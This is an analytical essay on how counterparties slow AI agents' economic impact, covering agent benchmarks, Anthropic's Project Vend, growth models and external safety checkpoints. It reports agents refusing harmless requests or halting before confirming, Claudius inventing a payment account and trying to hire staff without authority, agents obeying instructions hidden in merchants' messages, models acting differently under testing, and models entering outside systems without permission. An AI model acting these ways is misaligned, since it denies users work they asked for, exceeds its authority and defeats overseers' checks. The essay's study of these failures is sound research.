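The 32.0% figure for OSWorld 2.0 comes from Steel, which tracks published results. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a much higher score, 89.3%, for the company's newest model on part of a later version, but that score includes partial credit. Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 have about 27 checkpoints each, and a model that passed 24 of 27 on every task would score 89% without finishing any. Partial credit is a poor guide to how well an agent can complete transactions, since an order with the right part, price and quantity but the wrong address is of little use. Steel also warns that laboratories use different versions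 and grading, so the difference between 32.0% and 89.3% doesn't measure the gap between the two models.

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* reports that live websites blocked test agents as bots. For OSWorld 2.0, the lab therefore built its own inboxes, bank, team chat and insurance portal, which keep a fixed layout and never block an agent. This makes the scores reproducible, but it also removes most of what a counterparty does. The test bank has no fraud department, and the insurance portal has no claims handler to ask who filled in the form.

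Some tests on live sites avoid the same steps for safety. *CAP* (2026), which has 420 tasks on 108 websites, leaves out real purchases, private accounts and sending email. In ClawBench, by contrast, the agent goes through the whole process on the real site, and software intercepts only the last request, which would place the order. But Zhang and colleagues still had to exclude tasks that require a phone code or identity check.

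All eight models tested in ClawBench failed the same 68 of its 153 tasks. Some failures happened because sites blocked the agents as robots. In many others, the agents refused harmless requests, or filled in everything correctly but stopped before pressing the final "confirm" button. Website changes would not help with this early stopping, which may be a side effect of training models to be careful with irreversible actions.

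These models are several generations old, and real purchases suggest that the 33.3% figure is out of date. By late November 2026, agents were placing most of their orders on Forter's network through shops' ordinary pages. In the more recent EverydayBench, Huang and colleagues found that the best agents lost most of their points on research, often by claiming more than the cited page supported. A purchasing agent with this fault might report that a sensor is certified for drinking water when the data sheet lists it only as waterproof.

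### What an agent finds on real shopping sites

When an agent fails on a live site, it can be hard to tell whether the agent or the site caused the failure. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes by keeping the agent's task the same and varying the shop. They work for Evolutionairy AI, which is developing a system for settling agents' transactions.

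In a September 2026 experiment, two programs that openly identified themselves visited the websites of 555 merchants. Each program could read about three-quarters of the home pages, but neither could read the home page at 105 sites (19%). The share that neither could read was 29% among retailers and 43% among the 35 travel companies. Only 28 of 429 sites had published the file required by UCP, Google's shopping protocol. Agents can therefore reach far more shops through ordinary web pages than through the new protocols.

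The census covers only home pages on one day, and the programs carried no signature that a site could check. Some of the sites that refused them might admit an agent with a verified identity. A study cited in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) found a slightly lower rate, with 7–15% of the 10,000 most popular websites refusing automated visits, depending on the browser. The study missed pages that load without an error but contain nothing useful, such as a product list that shows only "Loading".

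An agent that gets into an online shop may still not learn the full price of a product. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues checked 330 online shops and could work out the full price, including tax and delivery, from the product and policy pages of only 18. This exaggerates the problem because their programs never opened a cart, and American shops normally add tax at checkout, where a shopping agent would see it as a person does. An AI model also reviewed a sample of the verdicts, and its own verdicts differed on 43% of the failures in that sample. The missing prices still slow comparison, because an agent with a fixed budget has to start a checkout at every shop it considers.

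They also looked at what could later prove the terms of an offer. In four detailed assessments, the agent's own record was the only evidence available before the purchase. If the pump maker's agent reported that a shop had promised free returns and the shop denied it, the pump maker would have little evidence beyond its own software's log.

### The Remote Labor Index

AI has improved very quickly at work that requires little contact with counterparties. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Human evaluators judge whether a client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's version.

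Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, when the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. It also reported 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1, which Fable 5.2 replaced.

In each project, a human freelancer had already found the client, agreed the price and received the files. The agent doesn't have to do any of this, buy anything or persuade a third party to act. Mazeika and colleagues also left out jobs that depend on talking with the client or working in a team. An agent that scores well can draw up plans for a house extension, but the score doesn't measure whether a planning office would accept them without an architect's name.

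The index measures what agents can do, while the tiny share of online orders that agents place measures how much people use them. The contrast between the index's rise and that small share therefore doesn't show that counterparties are holding agents back. A fair comparison would require data on how much of firms' internal work agents have taken over.

### Simulated markets

In November 2025, researchers at Microsoft released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which every counterparty has already adapted. In their main experiments, 100 agents acting for customers dealt with 300 agents acting for restaurants and home-improvement firms. All used one protocol to search, exchange messages, make proposals and pay.

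The strongest models came close to the best possible deals, but only when the search tool showed them the right businesses. Every model tended to accept the first proposal it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. Longer lists of search results didn't help much, because most models contacted only a few businesses.

Some of the simulated businesses cheated by inventing awards and customer reviews, or by hiding instructions to the customer's agent in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all these tricks, but some other models, including GPT-4o, sent all their payments to businesses that used hidden instructions. Even when two agents can exchange claims through a shared protocol, somebody still has to check whether the claims are true.

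Agents' preference for the first proposal also gives suppliers a reason to adapt. If buyers' agents usually take the first decent quote, a sensor company that answers in a second will win orders over a rival that answers the next morning. Suppliers might then automate their quotes to keep up with each other, without any buyer asking them to.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested the opposite case, a shop that has done nothing for agents. They built a mock online store and had AI models shop there by looking at its pages. For each visit they randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, reviews and labels to measure how much each affected what the models chose.

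The agents could shop from an ordinary page and, like people, preferred lower prices and better ratings. But they also favoured the top row, and different models favoured different columns. They tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to pick ones that the store endorsed, which supports the view of Shahidi and colleagues that agents are harder to sway with adverts. When an AI made small changes to a product's description to appeal to the buying agents, the product's market share sometimes rose substantially. A seller can adapt in this way in an afternoon, without building an interface.

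Both studies used models from 2025, and newer models may no longer show some of these behaviors. Even so, a purchasing manager would want to know that an agent's choice of supplier can depend on where the supplier appears on the page.

### Anthropic's shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the Stockholm café, have tested an agent in a real business since 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first trial, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for paying. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' requests. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, told it to buy from wholesalers and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

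Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. The trial can't show how suppliers treat an agent, because Andon Labs' staff played the wholesalers and no one outside the experiment received the agent's emails.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius now had a customer database, could see what it had paid for each item and could compare suppliers in a web browser. Few weeks still ended in a loss. According to Anthropic, one of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them.

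Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, which probably explains why the second was a poor check on the first.

Many of the remaining failures concerned contracts and verification:

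- An engineer proposed that the shop fix a price now for onions to be delivered in January. The two agents worked out terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 each, until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures.
- After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee who had reported it as a security guard for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's legal minimum.
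- During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had backed one suggestion. Claudius believed this, and then announced that an employee called Mihir had become the company's actual chief executive.
- Anthropic lent the system to the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters used a forged board document to push the chief executive aside. The shop gave away most of its stock, including a PlayStation.

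A supplier worries that it can't tell who is behind an agent. Claudius couldn't tell who it was dealing with either, and it was far too trusting. Better models should be harder to fool, but even a careful employee can't always spot a forged document without calling somebody or checking a register.

Claudius also never paid a supplier, because Anthropic withheld access to payments so that a person would approve every purchase. People delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. The suppliers therefore received an ordinary company order. The Stockholm café is better evidence that real wholesalers will deal with an agent.

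A third experiment, covered in *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026), moved from a shop to a marketplace. Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees and agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The negotiations worked well, but the participants were colleagues who had all agreed to take part. Nobody had to check whom an agent represented, and a seller who failed to deliver would have had to face the buyer at work.

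### Whether AI makes adaptation cheaper

AI could also speed up deployment by making it cheaper for counterparties to adapt. There is good evidence that AI can do parts of the work of adapting, but little evidence on how much it lowers the total cost of connecting two firms.

The most impressive programming example is Anthropic's report, relayed by Kuo, of how the payment company Stripe used Claude Fable 5 to update a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, a job that would have taken a team over two months. Stripe owned all of that code and could test it freely, but someone who connects two firms' systems also needs the other firm's documentation, an account with that firm and usually a test system. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino argue that an agent can read a service's documentation, write the code to use the service and fix that code when the service changes, but they don't measure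 how often this works.

The evidence on data formats is older. In *Can Foundation Models Wrangle Your Data?* (2022), Narayan, Chami and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few examples of tasks such as matching the columns of two databases and recognising the same product in two catalogues. It performed about as well as systems built for those tasks, or better, and today's models are much stronger. C.H. Robinson's agents do similar work when they turn customers' emails into price quotes.

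AI can also read contracts cheaply. *Better Call GPT* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024) found that the best models identified legal issues in contracts about as accurately as junior lawyers, in seconds instead of most of an hour, and at a tiny fraction of the cost. The researchers worked for Onit, a company that sells legal software. Reading contracts is only part of a legal department's work. If the supplier's contract makes the pump maker liable for every mistake its agent makes, a model can point this out, but the two firms still have to agree on different terms.

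Suppose connecting a supplier to a customer's agent takes ten working days. Programming and mapping take six, and getting access, testing with the customer and agreeing who pays for errors take four. If AI does the programming and mapping in minutes, the job shrinks to about four days. Small suppliers would gain a lot, because they had to pay a specialist for the other six. After that, even better AI programming would save almost nothing, and further progress would depend on how quickly the two firms deal with each other.

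### Interfaces, contracts and verification again

An adapter can provide most of the interface on its own. The main exceptions are sites that refuse agents, as the law largely allows, and steps that require a particular person, such as entering a code sent to the manager's phone. Using pages made for people is also slower and more expensive than using an API, which matters for a firm that places thousands of small orders but hardly at all for one that buys a single machine.

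An adapter can read and accept a supplier's contract terms, but it can't change who bears the loss when something goes wrong, because that requires the supplier's consent and sometimes an insurer's. The standard terms are good enough for a $180 wrench, but a firm will probably want to negotiate them before its agent orders $500,000 of parts.

Verification is the need that an adapter can't meet alone. A more capable agent can write a more convincing email, but so can a fraudster's agent, so the supplier learns less from a convincing email than it used to. It has to rely on something the sender can't produce on its own, such as a credential from an issuer the supplier trusts, a call to a number it already had, or money in its account. Payment in advance is enough for many small orders, and a buyer with a long record often needs no new check. But a new customer that wants 2,000 sensors on 30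 days' credit does need one, however well its agent uses the website.

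## Growth models: what the dependence implies for takeoff speed

A supplier's credit check may delay one sensor order by a few days. If similar delays affect most dealings between firms, they could slow AI's effect on the whole economy. Forecasters use the word "takeoff" for two kinds of very rapid change. In a capability takeoff, AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In an economic takeoff, AI's economic effects become very large. Slow counterparties could delay an economic takeoff by years while hardly affecting a capability takeoff.

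### Research, revenue and output

AI companies use AI to develop better AI. Their agents write code, run experiments and read the results on computers the companies own or rent, so no outside firm has to accept an agent's order or signature. Counterparties that supply chips, buildings and electricity can still limit how fast the companies grow, but human staff can order from them as usual, so they needn't adapt to agents.

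An AI company's revenue depends on its customers. A firm that buys a coding agent may have to change how its programmers work, but its suppliers don't have to change anything. AI companies can therefore sell a great deal before their customers' counterparties have to adapt. The writer Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total.

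Economy-wide output depends on counterparties the most, because nearly all products pass through several firms before reaching a buyer. A pump maker, for example, buys sensors, a contractor installs the pump, and a bank, an insurer and an inspector may all affect when it starts running.

### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose the pump maker takes 20 working days to buy from a new supplier. Its own staff need 16 days to write the specification, compare quotes and get approvals. They spend the other 4 days waiting for the supplier, its bank and its credit insurer. An agent that does the pump maker's part ten times faster cuts the 16 days to 1.6, so the purchase takes 5.6 days. An agent 100 times faster cuts the total to 4.16 days. No agent can get it below 4 days while those three work as before, so the purchase can become at most five times faster.

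In general, if a share s of a process waits on partners who have not changed, and the rest becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1/(s + (1 − s)/k).

The speedup stays below 1/s however large k becomes. With s = 0.2 the cap is 5, and with s = 0.5 it is 2. This formula is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

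The share s falls as partners adapt. In this table, it falls from 20% to 1% in equal yearly steps over either 20 or 3 years.

| Years since the start | Share waiting, 20-year path | Maximum speed-up | Share waiting, 3-year path | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5 | 20% | 5 |
| 1 | 19% | 5.2 | 14% | 7.3 |
| 2 | 18% | 5.5 | 7% | 14 |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | 1% | 100 |
| 10 | 11% | 9.5 | 1% | 100 |
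| 20 | 1% | 100 | 1% | 100 |

The cap takes more than ten years to double on the slow path and about a year and a half on the fast one. On both paths, most of the increase comes near the end, when the last few slow partners adapt.

The speed at which agents are deployed makes a large difference to annual economic growth, even if the final gain is the same. If agents could eventually raise output by 50%, that gain would add about 2 percentage points to annual growth if spread over 20 years, but about 14 if spread over 3 years, which almost anyone would call an economic takeoff.

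The cap limits how fast each order can be completed, but it may not limit how many orders a firm can place. The pump maker's agent can start a hundred purchases at once and do other work while it waits. A firm that mainly wants lower costs may therefore lose little from slow partners. It loses more if the partners also have limited capacity, for example if a sales office can answer only a hundred requests a day.

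The calculation also assumes that the process is fixed, but firms will try to change it. Before the pump maker had an agent, waiting took up 20% of the purchase time. Once the company's own part is ten times faster, waiting takes up 71% (4 of 5.6 days). The company then has more reason to pay a supplier for faster answers, keep extra sensors in stock or make its own sensors.

### Weak links in the whole economy

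*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies a similar idea to the American economy. In its model, output requires many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, which makes every task essential. Even if machines did some tasks infinitely well, the remaining tasks, the "weak links", would keep output finite.

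Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share c of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of GDP. If everything software does today were done infinitely well, GDP would rise by about 2% with σ at 0.5, and by less than 1% with σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They estimate that cognitive work AI might take over accounts for about a third of GDP. Doing all of that work infinitely well would raise GDP by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3, but would more than triple it with σ at 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody can measure directly for future AI.

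When σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to 1/(1 − c), the same rule as for the sensor purchase but with costs in place of time. Automating 80% of costs then multiplies output by five, whereas it only doubles output when σ is 0.3.

The cap is higher if people can move to the tasks that AI can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research this way. If AI does a share α of the research tasks and has unlimited computing power, L researchers can achieve at most

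L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

With α = 0.8 and σ = 0.3, this is about ten times what they could achieve alone, compared with twice if they can't move.

The lower cap is probably more accurate for dealings between firms. An AI company can move its own researchers from coding to whatever still needs people, but the pump maker can't move its buyers into the supplier's credit department.

#### Past automation and two futures

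Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. The estimate is rough, because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research to work out when machines took over each task, a measurement they call "heroic". With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss is 57%. In either case, the economy gained more from using machines for new tasks than from improving them at old ones. Likewise, the effect of AI agents on growth could depend more on how many kinds of trade they can enter than on how well they handle the ones already open to them.

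In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, if AI continues the pattern of past automation, in which machines improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be without any acceleration. The results are almost the same for 75 years whether people must permanently do 3% of tasks or machines eventually do all of them.

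If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry did, with a gap of 9.5 points a year, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. (A real economy would run into physical limits first.)

This model has no counterparties. A single representative firm stands for the economy, and it hands a task to a machine as soon as the machine is cheaper, without needing any other firm to agree. Jones and Tonetti give negotiating a delicate business deal as an example of work that people may keep for decades. That work involves a counterparty, but the model treats it like any other hard task.

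Adding a separate delay for counterparties to adapt would slow the forecast takeoff further, but it might count some of the delay twice. Firms in the past also had to wait for suppliers and customers to change, so historical automation rates already reflect some of that waiting.

#### Objections to weak links

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) objects that new ideas in the model raise productivity across all tasks at once, whereas real companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks. The model also can't represent AI improving AI, because it doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas. AI that works like an employee could make up for the slow growth of the human workforce, which causes much of the drag in the model.

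Coey is right that a bottleneck attracts effort. If slow credit checks were holding up billions of dollars of trade, many companies would try to sell faster ones. But research alone wouldn't remove this bottleneck, because suppliers would still have to decide to trust the new checks.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI in research, also cites a model in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation reaches new tasks fast enough. Economists who accept that weak links constrain growth can therefore still disagree about whether those links prevent a takeoff or only postpone it.

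### Davidson's compute-centric model and GATE

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) models takeoff with effective compute as the main input, meaning the amount of computation used to train AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Davidson measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could readily do all of them. His best guess was that the second kind of AI needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first.

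If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take four years. But in Davidson's model, growth speeds up along the way because more useful AI attracts more investment and AI does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms. Davidson put the chance of a takeoff in under three years at about 50%.

Davidson's definition of takeoff excludes most of the delay from counterparties, because it is based on what AI could "readily" do rather than how widely firms use it. AI can readily do a task if a firm could profitably use it after no more than a year of reorganising its work. A firm whose suppliers take 20 years to adapt doesn't lengthen this takeoff, so Davidson's three-year takeoff and a 20-year adaptation path could both be right.

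Epoch AI's GATE model (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) models AI development jointly with the rest of the economy. Investors choose how much to spend on chips, AI research and ordinary capital. Their spending raises effective compute, which determines the share of tasks that AI can do. Automation raises output, and part of the gain pays for more chips and research. Under the model's standard settings, this cycle raises growth far above any recorded rate well before AI can do every task.

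GATE includes some friction in the form of extra costs for rapid changes in investment and an optional setting that makes it harder for workers to change jobs. But no firm in the model has to wait for another firm to grant permission, build an interface or provide insurance. If partners were slow to allow AI to do tasks it could already do, firms would have less extra output to reinvest, which would slow the reinvestment cycle.

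### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with those methods, and the spread of those products. People, organisations and institutions can change only so fast, which limits how quickly the products spread even if the methods advance rapidly.

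Like Bryan, they cite the slow spread of electricity in factories. They also note that many tools for high-stakes predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, still use decades-old statistical methods. Companies need experience from limited use before they can safely extend a system, as developers of self-driving cars have found.

In this account, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss counterparties only alongside employees, regulators and the public. They use no formal model and don't estimate how much of the delay each group causes. Much of that delay would remain even if every supplier adapted tomorrow, because the adopting firm would still have to reorganise its own work.

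Agents' growth in 2026 fits some parts of this view better than others. Consumers adopted Muse within weeks because it could use shops' existing pages, but agents placed less than 1% of online orders on Black Friday.

### Takeoff inside laboratories

An AI company can improve its models quickly while most of the economy stays the same. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence that this has begun. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and the use of AI.

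According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models have improved at well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's central measure, an index that combines results from many benchmarks, has risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

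*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. Still, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That makes chip makers and power companies unlikely to be the cause either, since they supply the inputs for that compute.

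In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much more productive researchers must become to double the pace of AI progress. A model's capability depends on training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure may now be about 10. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

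If the acceleration builds on itself, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though Cotra treats this forecast as naive. The calculation accounts for a shortage of computing power for experiments and for ideas getting harder to find, but not for counterparties.

Tasks that AI can't do are bottlenecks inside AI laboratories too. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, applies similar arithmetic to coding at Anthropic. If half of the researchers' time goes to other necessary work, even instantaneous coding can only double their output. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. But Anthropic can redesign all of this work itself, without having to persuade thousands of other firms to redesign theirs.

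*Efficiency vs Capability* adds that better AI alone can't sustain an acceleration in research. AI has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and efficiency improvements have to let the company run more AI researchers on its chips. If either is too slow, growth eventually slows down. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year. However, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.)

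If a capability takeoff happens in this way, economic statistics may give little warning of it. A company could have AI far beyond human ability while GDP grows at its usual rate and suppliers still ask for a phone call before they extend credit. Such an AI would probably speed up adaptation, for example by designing better identity checks or making suppliers very attractive offers. That could move the economy from the 20-year path towards the 3-year one.

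Counterparties that adapt slowly may delay AI's benefits more than they reduce its risks. Someone who uses a powerful AI to break into the financial system, for example, doesn't need banks to accept the AI's orders. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may even bring some risks forward, because damage to one essential link can be very costly.

### New firms that trade with each other

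Counterparties that adapt slowly would matter less if new firms, built around AI from the start, traded mostly with each other. Suppose these firms produce 1% of output and double their output every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2% a year. Total growth is about 3% in the first year, which economists might attribute to an ordinary boom. By the fifth year it is about 15%, even though the older firms have not adapted.

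*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a similar pattern, which it calls core-periphery automation. In its model, AI needs data to learn a task, and firms produce that data by doing the task. A few fully automated sectors can produce more and more data that helps automate them further. If the data are of little use elsewhere, the rest of the economy automates slowly, but automation can spread from the core when tasks require similar skills.

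The obstacle in that model is a lack of useful data, so it leaves out suppliers that refuse agents or can't verify them. The idea that AI-based firms will leave slow partners behind does include counterparties, but it assumes the new firms can do without most of them. Hadfield and Koh's chapter gives one reason they might be able to, which is that AI could let a firm take over work it used to buy from others.

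A new firm can choose partners that accept agents, and it has no old purchasing department to reorganise. But AI-based firms still need land, electricity, chips and building permits, and most of their final customers are people. If 10% of their costs are purchases from slow partners they can't replace, the 1/s rule limits their gain to a factor of ten. That would still be enormous, so the older economy might slow these firms without preventing an economic takeoff.

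AI-based firms would also need customers. In the trading model of Cai and colleagues, total welfare is highest when the two sides buy everything from each other, but an outcome with no trade is always possible. A group of AI-based firms that sold to everyone but bought only from its own members would eventually run short of customers with money, unless its owners spent their profits outside the group.

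Software and AI companies are probably the nearest thing to such a group in 2026. They deliver most of their products over the internet and often buy computing power and software from one another. But their customers are mostly ordinary firms, so their growth doesn't show that they could grow without those firms.

### Forecasts and firms' use of AI

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), most of whom had expected slower progress. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. The forecast for the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro was 23% by the same date, but AI scored 53% a year before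 then.

Revenue also grew faster than most people had predicted. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes an especially fast takeoff, had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. (Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may prove too high.)

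Most forecasters, including Todd, did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. The lack of a visible effect on GDP is only weak evidence against a fast takeoff, because people who expected rapid progress in AI also predicted this lack.

AI revenue, at $100 billion, is still less than 0.1% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion. But two more years of eightfold annual growth would bring it to $6.4 trillion, or more than 5% of today's output. Customers probably wouldn't pay that much for help with internal work alone. To keep growing at this rate, AI companies would soon need agents to handle a large part of the dealings between firms, or AI to create a great deal of new business.

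Surveys of firms show slower change. According to US Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a quarter of American businesses use AI, though the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, and that share had stopped growing.

Neither survey measures how much counterparties slow firms down. A company can count as a user even if it only drafts letters with a chatbot, which its suppliers wouldn't notice. Computing and publishing firms may use AI more because they need less from slow partners, but their staff also have better technical skills and do more of their work on computers. Profits are an imperfect measure too. If every pump maker cuts its costs with AI and competition forces prices down by the same amount, customers gain but no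 pump maker reports higher profits.

### Other explanations for the gap

Capability can rise quickly while its economic effect stays small, because the effect also depends on how much work AI is allowed to do. Suppose agents can do 40% of the pump maker's dealings with suppliers, but only 10% of suppliers accept them. Agents then do 4% of this work. If better models can do 80% of it, agents still do only 8%. If half of the suppliers then accept agents, the share rises to 40%.

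Other obstacles could produce the same numbers. The 10% might be the share of departments that trust the agent, or the share of tasks that have clear enough written instructions. Bryan argues that firms need to loosen their own rules before they can benefit from agents. For example, AI can write software for a single project, but this is of little use if the IT department reviews every program like a large purchase from an outside vendor.

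Benchmarks also over-represent tasks with clear answers, and METR's findings apply only to such tasks. Much of a manager's work has no agreed answer, and much of the economy consists of physical work such as nursing and wiring. The strongest agents are only months old, and a company that signs annual contracts may not have had a chance to use them. Some work isn't worth automating at current prices.

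Anthropic's research is a useful comparison because reluctant counterparties have little influence on it. Cotra estimates that making researchers there about ten times as productive has only doubled the pace of progress. Other bottlenecks can evidently prevent much of the potential gain before any supplier or customer gets involved.

To isolate the effect of counterparties, researchers would have to compare similar work done by the same AI within and between firms. For example, a company might let one agent approve transfers of parts between its own warehouses and let another order the same parts from suppliers. If use of the internal agent spread much faster, even after allowing for differences in risk, that would be good evidence that counterparties caused the gap. Researchers can't make this comparison with the national surveys.

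For now, counterparties probably explain less of the gap than slow change within firms does. Their share could grow as AI removes the other obstacles. Suppose a firm needs five years to hand most of its purchasing to agents: four to reorganise its own work, then one to get suppliers ready. Counterparties cause a fifth of that delay. If AI cuts the reorganisation to six months, they cause two-thirds of the delay, although the total falls to a year and a half.

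## Safety checks at the points where agents meet other firms

If the pump maker's agent can't buy sensors until the supplier, the bank and the credit insurer agree to deal with it, each of them can set conditions. The supplier might ask for proof of who runs the agent, and the bank might limit how much the agent can spend. The dependence that slows agents down could therefore also make them safer, because it creates checkpoints that an agent's action must pass, where someone can inspect, refuse or record it.

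Most research on safe agents tries to change the AI itself, for example by training it to follow instructions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this to training drivers, and argues that agents also need the equivalent of traffic lights and speed cameras. If other parties restrict what an agent can do with them, they also limit the harm it can cause.

One reason not to rely on training alone, according to Hadfield and Koh, is that developers can't be sure what goal a trained model is pursuing. They cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code also began suggesting that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. A supplier can refuse an agent's suspicious order without understanding why the model misbehaves.

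The argument covers only harm that requires someone's consent, but harm can also occur without a transaction. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) describes how AI models entered outside organisations' systems without permission during tests in 2026.

### Five tests of a checkpoint

A useful checkpoint should meet five conditions:

1. **It is hard to avoid.** If the agent can get the same thing through another channel, the check only diverts it.
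2. **Few bodies run it.** A regulator can supervise five card networks more easily than five million suppliers, and a change in one network's rules reaches every shop that takes its cards.
3. **It is cheap to operate.** Firms will drop a check that costs more than the losses it prevents.
4. **It is hard to fake.** A fraudster's agent will present whatever evidence an honest one would.
5. **Someone is liable if it fails.** Otherwise, whoever runs the check has little reason to run it well.

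| Checkpoint | Hard to avoid? | Run by few bodies? | Cheap? | Hard to fake? | Someone liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity credential | No, while agents can use ordinary web pages | Not yet | Yes | Mostly, but thieves can steal keys | Only if the owner or issuer accepts liability |
| Payment authorisation | Mostly, for purchases | Yes, for cards | Yes | Mostly | Yes for theft, unclear for an agent's mistakes |
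| API access | Partly, since web pages and email may also work | No, except on large platforms | Yes | Mostly, but thieves can steal keys | Usually the account holder |
| Contract signing | Partly, since small orders need only a click | No | Only for standard terms | Partly | Usually the buyer |
| Insurance | No, where cover is optional | Fairly few | No, because insurers must assess each use | Partly, since buyers can misdescribe their agents | Yes, the insurer pays |
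| Release decision at the AI laboratory | Yes for outside users, no for the laboratory's own staff | Yes | Expensive per model, cheap per user | Partly, since a model may behave differently in tests | Unclear |

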